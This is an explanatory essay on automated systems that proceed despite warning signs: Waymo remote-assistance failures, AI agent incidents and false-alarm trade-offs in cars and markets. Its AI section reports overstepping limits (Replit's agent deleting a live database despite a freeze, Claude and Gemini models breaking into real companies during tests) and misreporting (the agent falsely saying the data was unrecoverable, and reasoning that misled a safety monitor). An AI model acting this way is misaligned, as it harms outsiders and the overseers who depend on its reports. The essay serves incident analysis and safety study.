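Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of agents on duty worldwide at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. That is enough only if requests are short and spread out. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. Neither Waymo nor the other six companies disclosed how often their cars send requests, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

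### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The account of the Austin incident comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that the agency may still revise. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, the school bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has no divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped.

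1. The Waymo car, with nobody inside, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

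In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Nobody crashed.

The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's answer. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at outdated video because of a slow connection. Neither explanation seems likely. The agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo says the one-way delay for its US centres is typically 150 milliseconds, and the bus had its signals on long enough for four cars to pass it.

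Four other drivers had already passed the bus when the agent answered, which may have misled the agent into thinking the bus's signals were off. The agent may also have felt pressed for time, since Waymo judges agents on speed as well as accuracy.

### What the question left out

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus or a school bus with its lights off. If an agent answered "No" because of a mistake about one of these, the software could not identify which. Separate questions would have let it compare each answer with its own observations. The NTSB does not say whether the agent could also answer "I can't tell".

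The agent only had to answer a question of fact, and the NTSB's account does not mention the agent being asked whether the car should drive on. But the answer removed the car's reason for stopping, so in practice it worked as permission to go. An agent who had to approve "drive past this bus" might have looked longer or checked for children in the road.

Waymo's safeguard against bad advice may not cover this kind of answer. As an example of the software overruling an agent, the company describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Software can make that check by predicting a collision. On East Oltorf Street, the lane ahead of the car may have been clear, and the danger was that a child might step into it. If the software looks only for conflicts with objects it can detect, it would have had no basis for rejecting the "No". Markey's office concluded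 that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

### How much weight the answer deserved

The car had stopped before it sent the question, so its software had some evidence of a bus with active signals. Whether that evidence should have outweighed the answer depends on how strong it was and how often agents make mistakes. Neither figure is public. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 90 percent, and agents answer correctly 98 percent of the time. In 1,000 such stops:

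- 900 buses have active signals, and agents wrongly answer "No" for 18 of them.
- 100 buses do not, and agents correctly answer "No" for 98 of them.

Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 are wrong, so a car that obeyed every "No" would drive past a loading bus in about 16 percent of those cases. If the software had initially put the chance that the bus was loading at 50 percent, only 2 percent of the "No" answers would be wrong.

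Waiting for a school bus usually takes a minute or so, but passing one can kill a child. A 16 percent chance that the signals are on is therefore far too high for a car to pass, and even 2 percent is uncomfortably high. The 98 percent figure may also be too high, because the cars send people the views that are hard to interpret.

If the car ignored every "No", it would sit behind a parked, empty bus all morning whenever its software mistook a reflection for a flashing light. Requiring two agents to answer "No" independently would cut the share of wrong permissions in the example from 16 percent to about 0.4 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because two people watching the same unclear video will often make the same mistake. The car could also keep checking for itself and stay put as long as its cameras detected an extended stop arm.

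### Passing school buses without a question

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months, and in the cases the company has explained, it has not mentioned any request to an agent. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car approached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

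In December Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. According to its filing with NHTSA, the cars were designed not to hold up "priority vehicles" such as buses. A software release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and drive it on to clear the road. The filing does not mention Atlanta, but it dates the first known event to the same day.

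Getting out of a bus's way is a sensible routine response when the bus is trying to pull out. But a bus with its stop arm extended is not about to move, so a car cannot be holding it up. The extended arm was evidence against the software's conclusion that the car was in the way. Cruise's software also had evidence against its conclusion after the pedestrian collision in San Francisco.

Waymo installed the remedy between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that cars no longer put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped. The violations continued:

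| Date | Incident or count | Did the car ask a person? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations that Waymo links to the recalled defect | Waymo's filing mentions no request |
| By 20 November 2025 | 19 violations counted by the Austin school district | Not public |
| 12 January 2026 | Austin, East Oltorf Street | Yes, and the agent answered "No" |
| 14 January 2026 | Austin, a bus on a special-needs route | Not public |
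| 25 March 2026 | Austin, a bus loading children | Not public |

Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, cited the district's figure of 19 incidents in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an e-mail to Waymo. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* covers the March incident. In one of the violations before the recall, the car drove past while a student was still in the road, according to a letter from the district that Government Technology quotes.

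Five of the violations happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November. Those may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, but the January and March incidents happened well after Waymo had finished installing it.

The East Oltorf Street incident could have happened even if the update worked perfectly. The update changed how the software weighs holding up a bus against staying stopped, and the filing does not address wrong answers from agents. Five weeks before the incident, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote agents played around school buses and what criteria the software or an agent used to decide that a car could proceed. It also asked for the time of any request for assistance in each incident, which would separate the software's errors from the agents'.

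On 6 November 2026, less than two weeks before Waymo's latest closed-lane recall, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is confidential. A query is also not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure, though, because a violation leads to one only if a camera or a witness records it and someone follows it up.

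In November 2025, the district demanded that Waymo stop driving in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the software. Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stand down after documented proof that its cars are breaking the law. Waymo can reply that human drivers also pass school buses, as five did on East Oltorf Street, and its safety board considered such figures before deciding on the recall. But that comparison concerns average risk, and it does not explain why a company that knew of a specific fault, at known hours and around children, should keep driving at those hours while it worked on a repair.

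### The power cut in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what happened. The company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. This is the correct response, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes also asked a human agent to confirm that it could go. With so many signals out at once, these requests created a backlog, and the late answers added to the congestion.

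Waymo had introduced the confirmations during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. Its designers had therefore planned for a dark signal, but not for hundreds of them on the same afternoon. Each car followed a procedure written for an isolated dark signal. The number of cars sending the same request showed that this situation was different. No single car could detect that number, but Waymo's request system could have counted the requests.

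Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, it disclosed that it had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. The same failure can therefore increase the number of cars that need help and take away the places where they would go. Stanford CIS noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars in a particular order. That is hard if remote assistance treats each car separately.

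### How a queue of cars builds up

Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 600 cars are driving in the affected area and 20 agents are free to help them. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so the agents can give 40 answers a minute. A car that is waiting does not send new requests. If requests come in faster than 40 a minute, cars pile up in the queue until the ones still moving send exactly 40 a minute:

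cars still moving = answers per minute × minutes of driving between requests

If each car needs an answer after every 5 minutes of driving, only 40 × 5 = 200 cars can be moving at a time. The other 400 stand in the road, each waiting 400 ÷ 40 = 10 minutes for an answer.

| Driving time between requests | Agents | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 | About 15 | About 30 seconds |
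| 10 minutes | 20 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 20 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 40 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |

At one request every 20 minutes, the service works well. When requests are four times as frequent, the wait is twenty times as long, which may be why smaller outages had not exposed the problem. Doubling the number of agents still leaves 200 cars in the road, but cutting requests back to one every 20 minutes nearly eliminates the queue.

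Real cars would do better than the example in that their software resolves many questions before a person answers, but worse in that a stopped car holds up the traffic behind it, including other robotaxis.

Waymo chose to reduce the requests by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is reasonable. On an ordinary day, a single dark signal might mean the car's camera is faulty, so it is worth having an agent check. During a known outage, a car should expect dark signals, and an agent's confirmation adds little.

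However, the change also removes a check, since an agent looking at the intersection might notice an officer the software had missed. Police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark intersections that Saturday, and in May 2026 a Waymo car that had stopped for an officer started moving again and was in a collision. A car could cross decisively where it detects only a dark signal, and still contact an agent when a person is standing in the road.

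Other companies describe ways to cope when agents are scarce. Zoox, which runs robotaxis, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of robotaxis available if necessary. Aurora said that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. That works for one truck, but in a city-wide outage hundreds of cars would be looking for somewhere to pull over on the same blocked streets, so it is safer to limit the number of cars on the road before requests start to queue.

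### When asking a person helps

An agent is most useful when they know or can do something the car cannot, and when the car can wait safely for the answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The child reported minor injuries. A person is well suited to calling for help and choosing where to leave the car, and the car could safely stand still.

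In Austin, the agent had no such advantage. The agent had to judge what a bus's lights were doing from a screen in another state, while the car was at the scene with its own cameras. People still interpret some images better than software does, so asking the agent could help. But the agent's answer to such a question is one more uncertain observation, and the software should combine it with its own observations instead of replacing them.

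If an agent wrongly tells a car to stay behind a school bus, the car loses a minute, but if the agent wrongly tells it to go, it drives past children. An answer that makes the car more cautious can therefore take effect at once, while one that releases it from a stop should need agreement from the car's own sensors or a second agent. On East Oltorf Street, Waymo's cars had already stopped, and the software let them go after a one-word answer.

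## AI agents that treated live systems as test systems

Waymo's software sent a person a question when it was in doubt, but an AI agent can write down its doubt and then carry on regardless. In a 2026 security exercise, a model from the AI company Anthropic wrote that a website "smells like the REAL internet". It dismissed the idea one step later and went on to publish harmful software, which outside organisations installed. A year earlier, a coding agent had deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had forbidden all changes.

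### How an AI agent works

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that continues whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model connected to tools, and it works in a loop:

1. A person gives the model a task and some instructions.
2. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page.
3. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
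4. The model receives the text so far and writes its next request.

A long task can take thousands of rounds with nobody reading along. Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before each request, and developers can store it.

In Uber's test car, information got lost between separate components. In an agent, one model both interprets results and chooses the next action, so a sign in the results that the situation is new has usually reached the part that decides. The remaining question, the fifth asked of each case, is whether the sign influenced the model enough to change its action.

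Programmers normally try changes on a test system before making them on the live system that customers use, also called "production". Deleting test data is routine, but the same command destroys real records if it reaches the live system.

### The deleted database at Replit

Replit runs an online service where customers build software by instructing an AI agent. On 18 July 2025 one customer, Jason Lemkin of the company SaaStr, wrote on X that Replit had deleted his entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown". A code freeze is a period when nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it.

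The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records the deletion only as reported, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed two days later that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. He wrote that this "should never be possible".

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, it claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. The agent's claim also contradicted Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, which states that a restore covers database changes.

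Much of the press coverage repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". According to Tom's Hardware, the agent said this when Lemkin questioned it about what had happened. The explanation is weak evidence of what the agent had registered before the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards, from a text that already contained the deletion and a customer's complaints. A remorseful confession is a likely continuation of such a text, whatever computation produced the deletion command. The agent had also just given a false account of the restore function.

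Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers stopped copies of a model in the middle of a task and asked whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged that they might in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read.

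The public accounts rely on messages from after the deletion, so nobody outside Replit can tell whether the agent lost track of the freeze or gave it too little weight. The record from before the deletion would be better evidence. It would show whether the freeze was still in the text the model received, whether the model's reasoning mentioned it, and whether any result identified the database as live.

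Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent that wrongly deletes a table during development deletes only a copy. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also improved its restore function and announced a "planning-only" mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. The separation protects only what Replit has separated, however, and finished work must still move to the live system at some point.

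### What Anthropic's models had been told

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found these break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and reached the AI platform Hugging Face.

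The tests, built by an outside firm called Irregular, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The prompts did not state which systems were off limits. The open connection was the unforeseen situation, and an attack was the routine response in such an exercise.

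In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed:

| Model | What it did outside the test | What its reasoning stated about the target | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one; copied and altered user records | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
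| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed; entered one security firm's database | Simulated, with brief doubts | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Entered a company's system while looking for its own target, which had shut down | A replica of the whole internet; at the end, real | The model stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's details | Part of the exercise | The run used up its budget |

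The agents encountered many signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 had reached a working website with 433 users, whom it described in its reasoning as "real app users". The research model checked a security certificate against the publicly known original and found that they matched exactly. Mythos 5 met protections against automated sign-ups and looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account, far beyond what an exercise would normally require.

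In the step after the "REAL internet" remark, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the environment was simulated, because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that issued the security certificates and because the computers showed the year as 2026. The date probably looked wrong because the model's training data ended earlier. Security companies' scanners later installed the package, and Mythos 5 described the scanners in its reasoning as scripted parts of the exercise.

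### Doubt that did not change the action

In the earlier cases, investigators had to work out the meaning of numbers and labels that the machines had recorded, but the records of these AI agents contain sentences. To test whether a system that writes "this may be real" is likely to stop, Anthropic used *resampling*, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the recorded text, sometimes after editing the evidence, and counted how often it took each action over many repetitions.

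In replays, the researchers added signs that the system was real just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it continued anyway stayed at about 45 percent. In one replay, it wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

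The researchers did stop the model from publishing the package by the original route in every replay when they inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet. In 22 percent of those replays, though, the model looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

So "might be real" had almost no effect on behavior, although "is real" had a large one. When an action could harm strangers, the possibility alone should have a large effect. Asked for the probability that its target was a real third party, Mythos 5 answered 5 percent. If that figure were right, one run in twenty would attack an outsider, and the other nineteen would at best solve an exercise. When the researchers asked why it was continuing at 5 percent, it lowered its estimate to 1 to 2 percent or less and did not stop. Across many such exchanges, the model withdrew its earlier admission in 56 percent of cases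 and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

Waymo's car at the flooded road also calculated that it might be in danger, and it slowed down. Judging by these replays, Mythos 5's doubt had little effect beyond changing what the model wrote next.

The research model is the more hopeful case because it stopped. After 1,238 actions, it recognised a real company's name in its reasoning and declared the company out of bounds. In July, Anthropic cited this as a sign that its newer models might behave better. The replays weakened that interpretation, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of them. If every ten actions gave an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would have had a 43 percent chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If the chances are linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

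### Google's Gemini model

A Gemini model also entered the systems of three real companies in May 2026 during Irregular's tests, as Google confirmed that September after a report in The Wall Street Journal. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) likewise attributes this to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real company, as in the Opus 4.7 incident, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

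Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports Google's statement that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the companies were real. Until then, the model had taken the sites to be within the scope of the test, according to Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, who is quoted in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. The coverage does not identify which evidence led Gemini to conclude that the companies were real, or how many actions it took between the first such evidence and stopping.

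According to Google, Gemini stopped in all three incidents, which is a better record than Anthropic's models had. Google has published no transcript or replays to support this, and Anthropic first described its research model in much the same way. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Gemini with Claude, which it says did not stop. That is true of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 but not of the research model. The outlet also reports that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, since the model stopped only after it had entered each company's system.

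### Why the agents carried on

In July, Anthropic explained that the models had mistakenly believed they were working in a test environment. They had been told that there was no internet access, and test environments often contain realistic details, so a realistic target was weak evidence that it was live. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave this explanation in September, writing that the environment had "lied to the model by accident". Some evidence supports it. The research model found a few things that did look fake, including implausibly fast replies, and it reasoned at length about whether the target was real before reaching the wrong answer.

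The explanation fits Mythos 5 badly. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident without the preceding history, and they judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled about 1 percent that way. The model could evidently recognize results from real systems, but something in the preceding text changed its judgment. The gap was smaller for the research model, at 66 percent against 31 percent, in the period when it was weighing whether the systems were real.

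Anthropic therefore withdrew its July claim about what the models believed, and now describes their reasoning as biased towards whatever let the task continue. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin also faulted the company for a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed the incidents on the misconfiguration. Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state, and the results hinted at unstated doubts behind some of Mythos 5's confident sentences. The tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic does not treat the results as decisive.

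Pressure to finish the task explains more. The early Opus 4.6 model accidentally broke its own target, recognised that the exercise was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work. The model tried seven more times and searched for other machines between attempts. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to give up and a promise of no penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Nobody was available to answer the models' questions in any of these runs.

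A model's own recent actions seem to add to the pressure. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only named systems were in scope, and varied how long before the next decision it appeared:

| Turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

If Replit's agent worked in a similar way, a freeze declared early in a long session could have had much less influence on it by the time of the deletion. This guess is based on another company's model, but it fits the facts better than panic does.

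Pressure cannot fully explain the behavior, because models differ widely under the same pressure. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. Training seems to account for part of the difference. Anthropic had some training tasks that were impossible by design and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left them out of Mythos 5's training because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now calls this a mistake. The simulated runs are imperfect evidence, because a model that writes "this is a simulation" during one is correct.

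The agents' instructions may also have permitted what they did. A capture-the-flag prompt tells the model to attack, and these prompts set no limits. This is the best explanation for Opus 4.7, which acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised did. Opus 4.7 acted against the site in about 69 percent of unedited replays, in 23 percent when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when the operator forbade it. Even so, the model had little basis for thinking it was authorised. It first put the chance at 95 percent, then conceded, when asked who had granted permission, that nobody had. This explanation does not fit the Replit incident, because the customer's instructions forbade the change.

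Training on mock websites, which Anthropic uses for many tasks, may also contribute. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the site was fake. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports a later disclosure that Claude agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real US State Department website and sent police a false tip about a murder. The article does not give the cause, but agents trained on mock forms might well act this way.

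Anthropic did most of this analysis on its own models and used other models to grade the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to the transcripts.

### Using the remark

In the three incidents Anthropic studied closely, the model wrote down its doubt before the worst of the damage. Mythos 5 did so at action 81 and published the package at around action 1,400. The research model debated whether the internet was real about 140 actions before it broke into anything. Opus 4.7 wrote "real website" some 20 actions before it downloaded user data in bulk. A program outside the model could have paused each run at the first such sentence and called a person. It is unknown how often the program would also have paused harmless exercises, and models do not always write down their doubts, so it would miss some.

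A monitor that takes a model's reasoning at face value can miss actions it would otherwise flag. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, itself a language model, over the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged about 1 percent of the actions. The model's reasoning had led the monitor, too, to conclude that everything was simulated. When the monitor saw only the actions and results, it flagged about 50 percent. Doubts in a model's written reasoning should therefore count as grounds for pausing, but a monitor should give no weight to its reassurances.

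Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck said in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". He wants test networks to block outside connections by default, a remedy similar to Replit's separate databases, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation suits tests and practice data, but an agent that files forms or books travel has to reach live sites to be useful, so its developer still needs a way to make the agent's doubt affect what it does.

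## Why designers let systems ignore warnings: the cost of false alarms

Designers often have good reason to let a system continue after a weak sign of danger, because most weak signs are false alarms. Uber delayed emergency braking for one second because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Knight Capital's staff generally did not read the automatic e-mails that named the faulty function.

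A detector can miss a real danger or react when there is none, and its designers usually balance the two errors by setting a threshold. For example, a car might brake when its software estimates at least an 80 percent chance of an obstacle. If the engineers lower the threshold to 20 percent, the car will hit fewer obstacles but brake more often for shadows. With the same sensors and software, moving the threshold can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

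### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Suppose that a particular kind of dangerous novelty occurs once in ten million miles. A detector catches 99 percent of these events and also fires wrongly once in 10,000 miles, which for many drivers would mean about one false alarm a year. Over a billion miles:

- The cars meet 100 real dangers, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- The detector fires wrongly 100,000 times.

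That is about 1,010 false alarms for each true one. In general:

false alarms per true alarm = false alarms per mile ÷ (dangers per mile × share caught)

If a real danger arises once in ten million miles, a detector that catches every danger but gives a false alarm every 10,000 miles would give 1,000 false alarms for each true one. For half of its alarms to be true, it could give a false alarm only once in ten million miles.

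If the car brakes hard at every alarm, it brakes needlessly 100,000 times to prevent at most 99 crashes. If one in 1,000 of those stops caused a rear-end collision, the detector would cause about as many crashes as it prevented. It might still be worth having, since rear-end collisions are often less severe, but the benefit would be far smaller than "99 percent" suggests.

Having a person check every alarm seems a smaller burden by comparison. At 30 seconds each, 1,010 alarms take about eight and a half hours, or one long working day for each real danger. Keeping that person attentive is harder, because answering "nothing there" every time would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Many alarms may also arrive at once, as Waymo's requests did in the San Francisco power cut.

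False alarms can also teach drivers to override the system. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would experience one false alarm a year and a true one about once in a thousand years. A driver who gets used to pressing the accelerator whenever the car brakes for nothing may also press it when the obstacle is real.

The ratio of false to true alarms depends heavily on how common the danger is. If it occurs once in 10,000 miles, about half of the same detector's alarms are true. A single detector that covers 100 kinds of rare danger with the same rate of false alarms also does better, giving about ten false alarms for each true one. A hundred separate detectors would keep the ratio at a thousand to one and produce a false alarm every 100 miles. This favours broad signs, such as other drivers avoiding an empty lane, if engineers can keep false alarms from them equally rare, which is difficult.

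### Unnecessary braking in Teslas

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Teslas that braked suddenly for no visible reason, which drivers call "phantom braking". NHTSA had received 354 complaints about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars, according to its *ODI Resume* (2022). The inquiry covered cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (a more advanced form of partial driving automation), but not the separate emergency braking system.

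When NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, it had 1,182 reports of its own and 25,731 from Tesla, or about 25,900 after removing duplicates, among 695,000 cars. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a typical case as a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often on a sunny day with shadows on the road. The braking ranges from mild (10 mph over three seconds, or 1.5 m/s²) to near the limit of the tyres (20 mph in one second, or 8.9 m/s²). Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

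Some of the data fit the timing of Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Radar had caused false alarms at overhead signs, so the switch may have replaced one source of false alarms with another. In February and March 2022 the company released software updates to reduce the braking. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

NHTSA found no crashes or injuries and closed the inquiry without requiring any action, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect. The complaint counts are a poor measure of how often the cars braked, because complaints rose after press coverage and after the agency's own announcement.

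The absence of crashes is more informative, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision per event would have produced about 26 collisions across the 25,900 reported events. The true chance was probably much lower, at least for a short slowdown with a driver ready to override it. This does not show that needless braking is safe in general, because a driverless car has no driver to override the braking, and a car that stops completely is a greater hazard to the traffic behind it.

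### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

False alarms can also slow a recovery. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges first introduced simple pauses for individual shares and then, from April 2013, a system called *limit up-limit down*. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's average price over the past five minutes. If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). For larger securities, the band in 2015 was 10 percent either way in the first 15 minutes of the day and 5 percent after that.

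On 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was down more than 5 percent before the 9:30 a.m. open, according to the SEC research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). By 9:35 the fund had hit its low, down 7.8 percent, according to the note's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Five minutes later it was back above its opening price.

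The system halted trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), citing the SEC's note, reported that 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), and 220 were in other securities. An ETF holds shares or other assets, and investors trade the fund itself on an exchange. Its price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

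That method needs current prices for both, and many were missing. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares by hand on volatile days, and only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there had started trading on it by 9:35. The halts then stopped trading in the funds as well, sometimes within a minute of the previous reopening. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, complained about this in *Traders, Start Your Engines* and blamed exchanges for having different reopening rules. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 traded above the value of the shares it held until 9:37, while another traded well below that value until 9:43, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Calls for Enhanced Scrutiny of Exchange-traded Funds (ETFs)*.

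The best evidence that the halts did harm is their timing. Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, his summary of the SEC's note, that 60 percent of the halts occurred while prices were rising from their lows, so the system was interrupting those securities' return to normal.

But the falls began with selling and a shortage of buyers, as on 6 May 2010, and the halts then made the funds harder to price. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times more likely to pause than those with the smallest, and funds that lost the most waiting orders were five times more likely. A fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index also fell far below the value of the shares it held, even though every Nasdaq share opened on time.

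Another safeguard failed in the opposite way on the same morning. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index would have stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes. But the published index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on their main exchange, so it showed a fall of only 5.2 percent, although the largest fund tracking it had dropped 7.8 percent. As a result, the market-wide halt did not trigger. It is unclear whether a halt would have helped, since prices recovered within minutes.

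In 2017 the exchanges changed how trading restarts after a halt. The main exchange for a security now holds an auction first. If the auction cannot find a price within the permitted range, the exchange extends the auction and widens the range step by step. By 2019 the exchanges had reported stable prices after halts, including during the turbulence of February 2018, but the change had not yet been tested on a day like 24 August.

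The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the system permanent, describes the same trade-off as the detector example. Bands that are too wide allow trades at absurd prices, and bands that are too narrow cause halts that prevent the market from finding a price. The order also approved halving the bands in the first 15 minutes of trading. Past data suggested that this could raise the number of shares reaching a limit each day from 1.3 to 5.5, although the exchanges expected traders to adapt.

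### Responses between ignoring and stopping

Designers can usually choose a response between carrying on as normal and stopping. The share-trading system, for example, first blocks trades outside the price band and halts trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band. According to the SEC, prices moved away from the edge within five seconds in more than 90 percent of cases, so most alarms ended without a halt.

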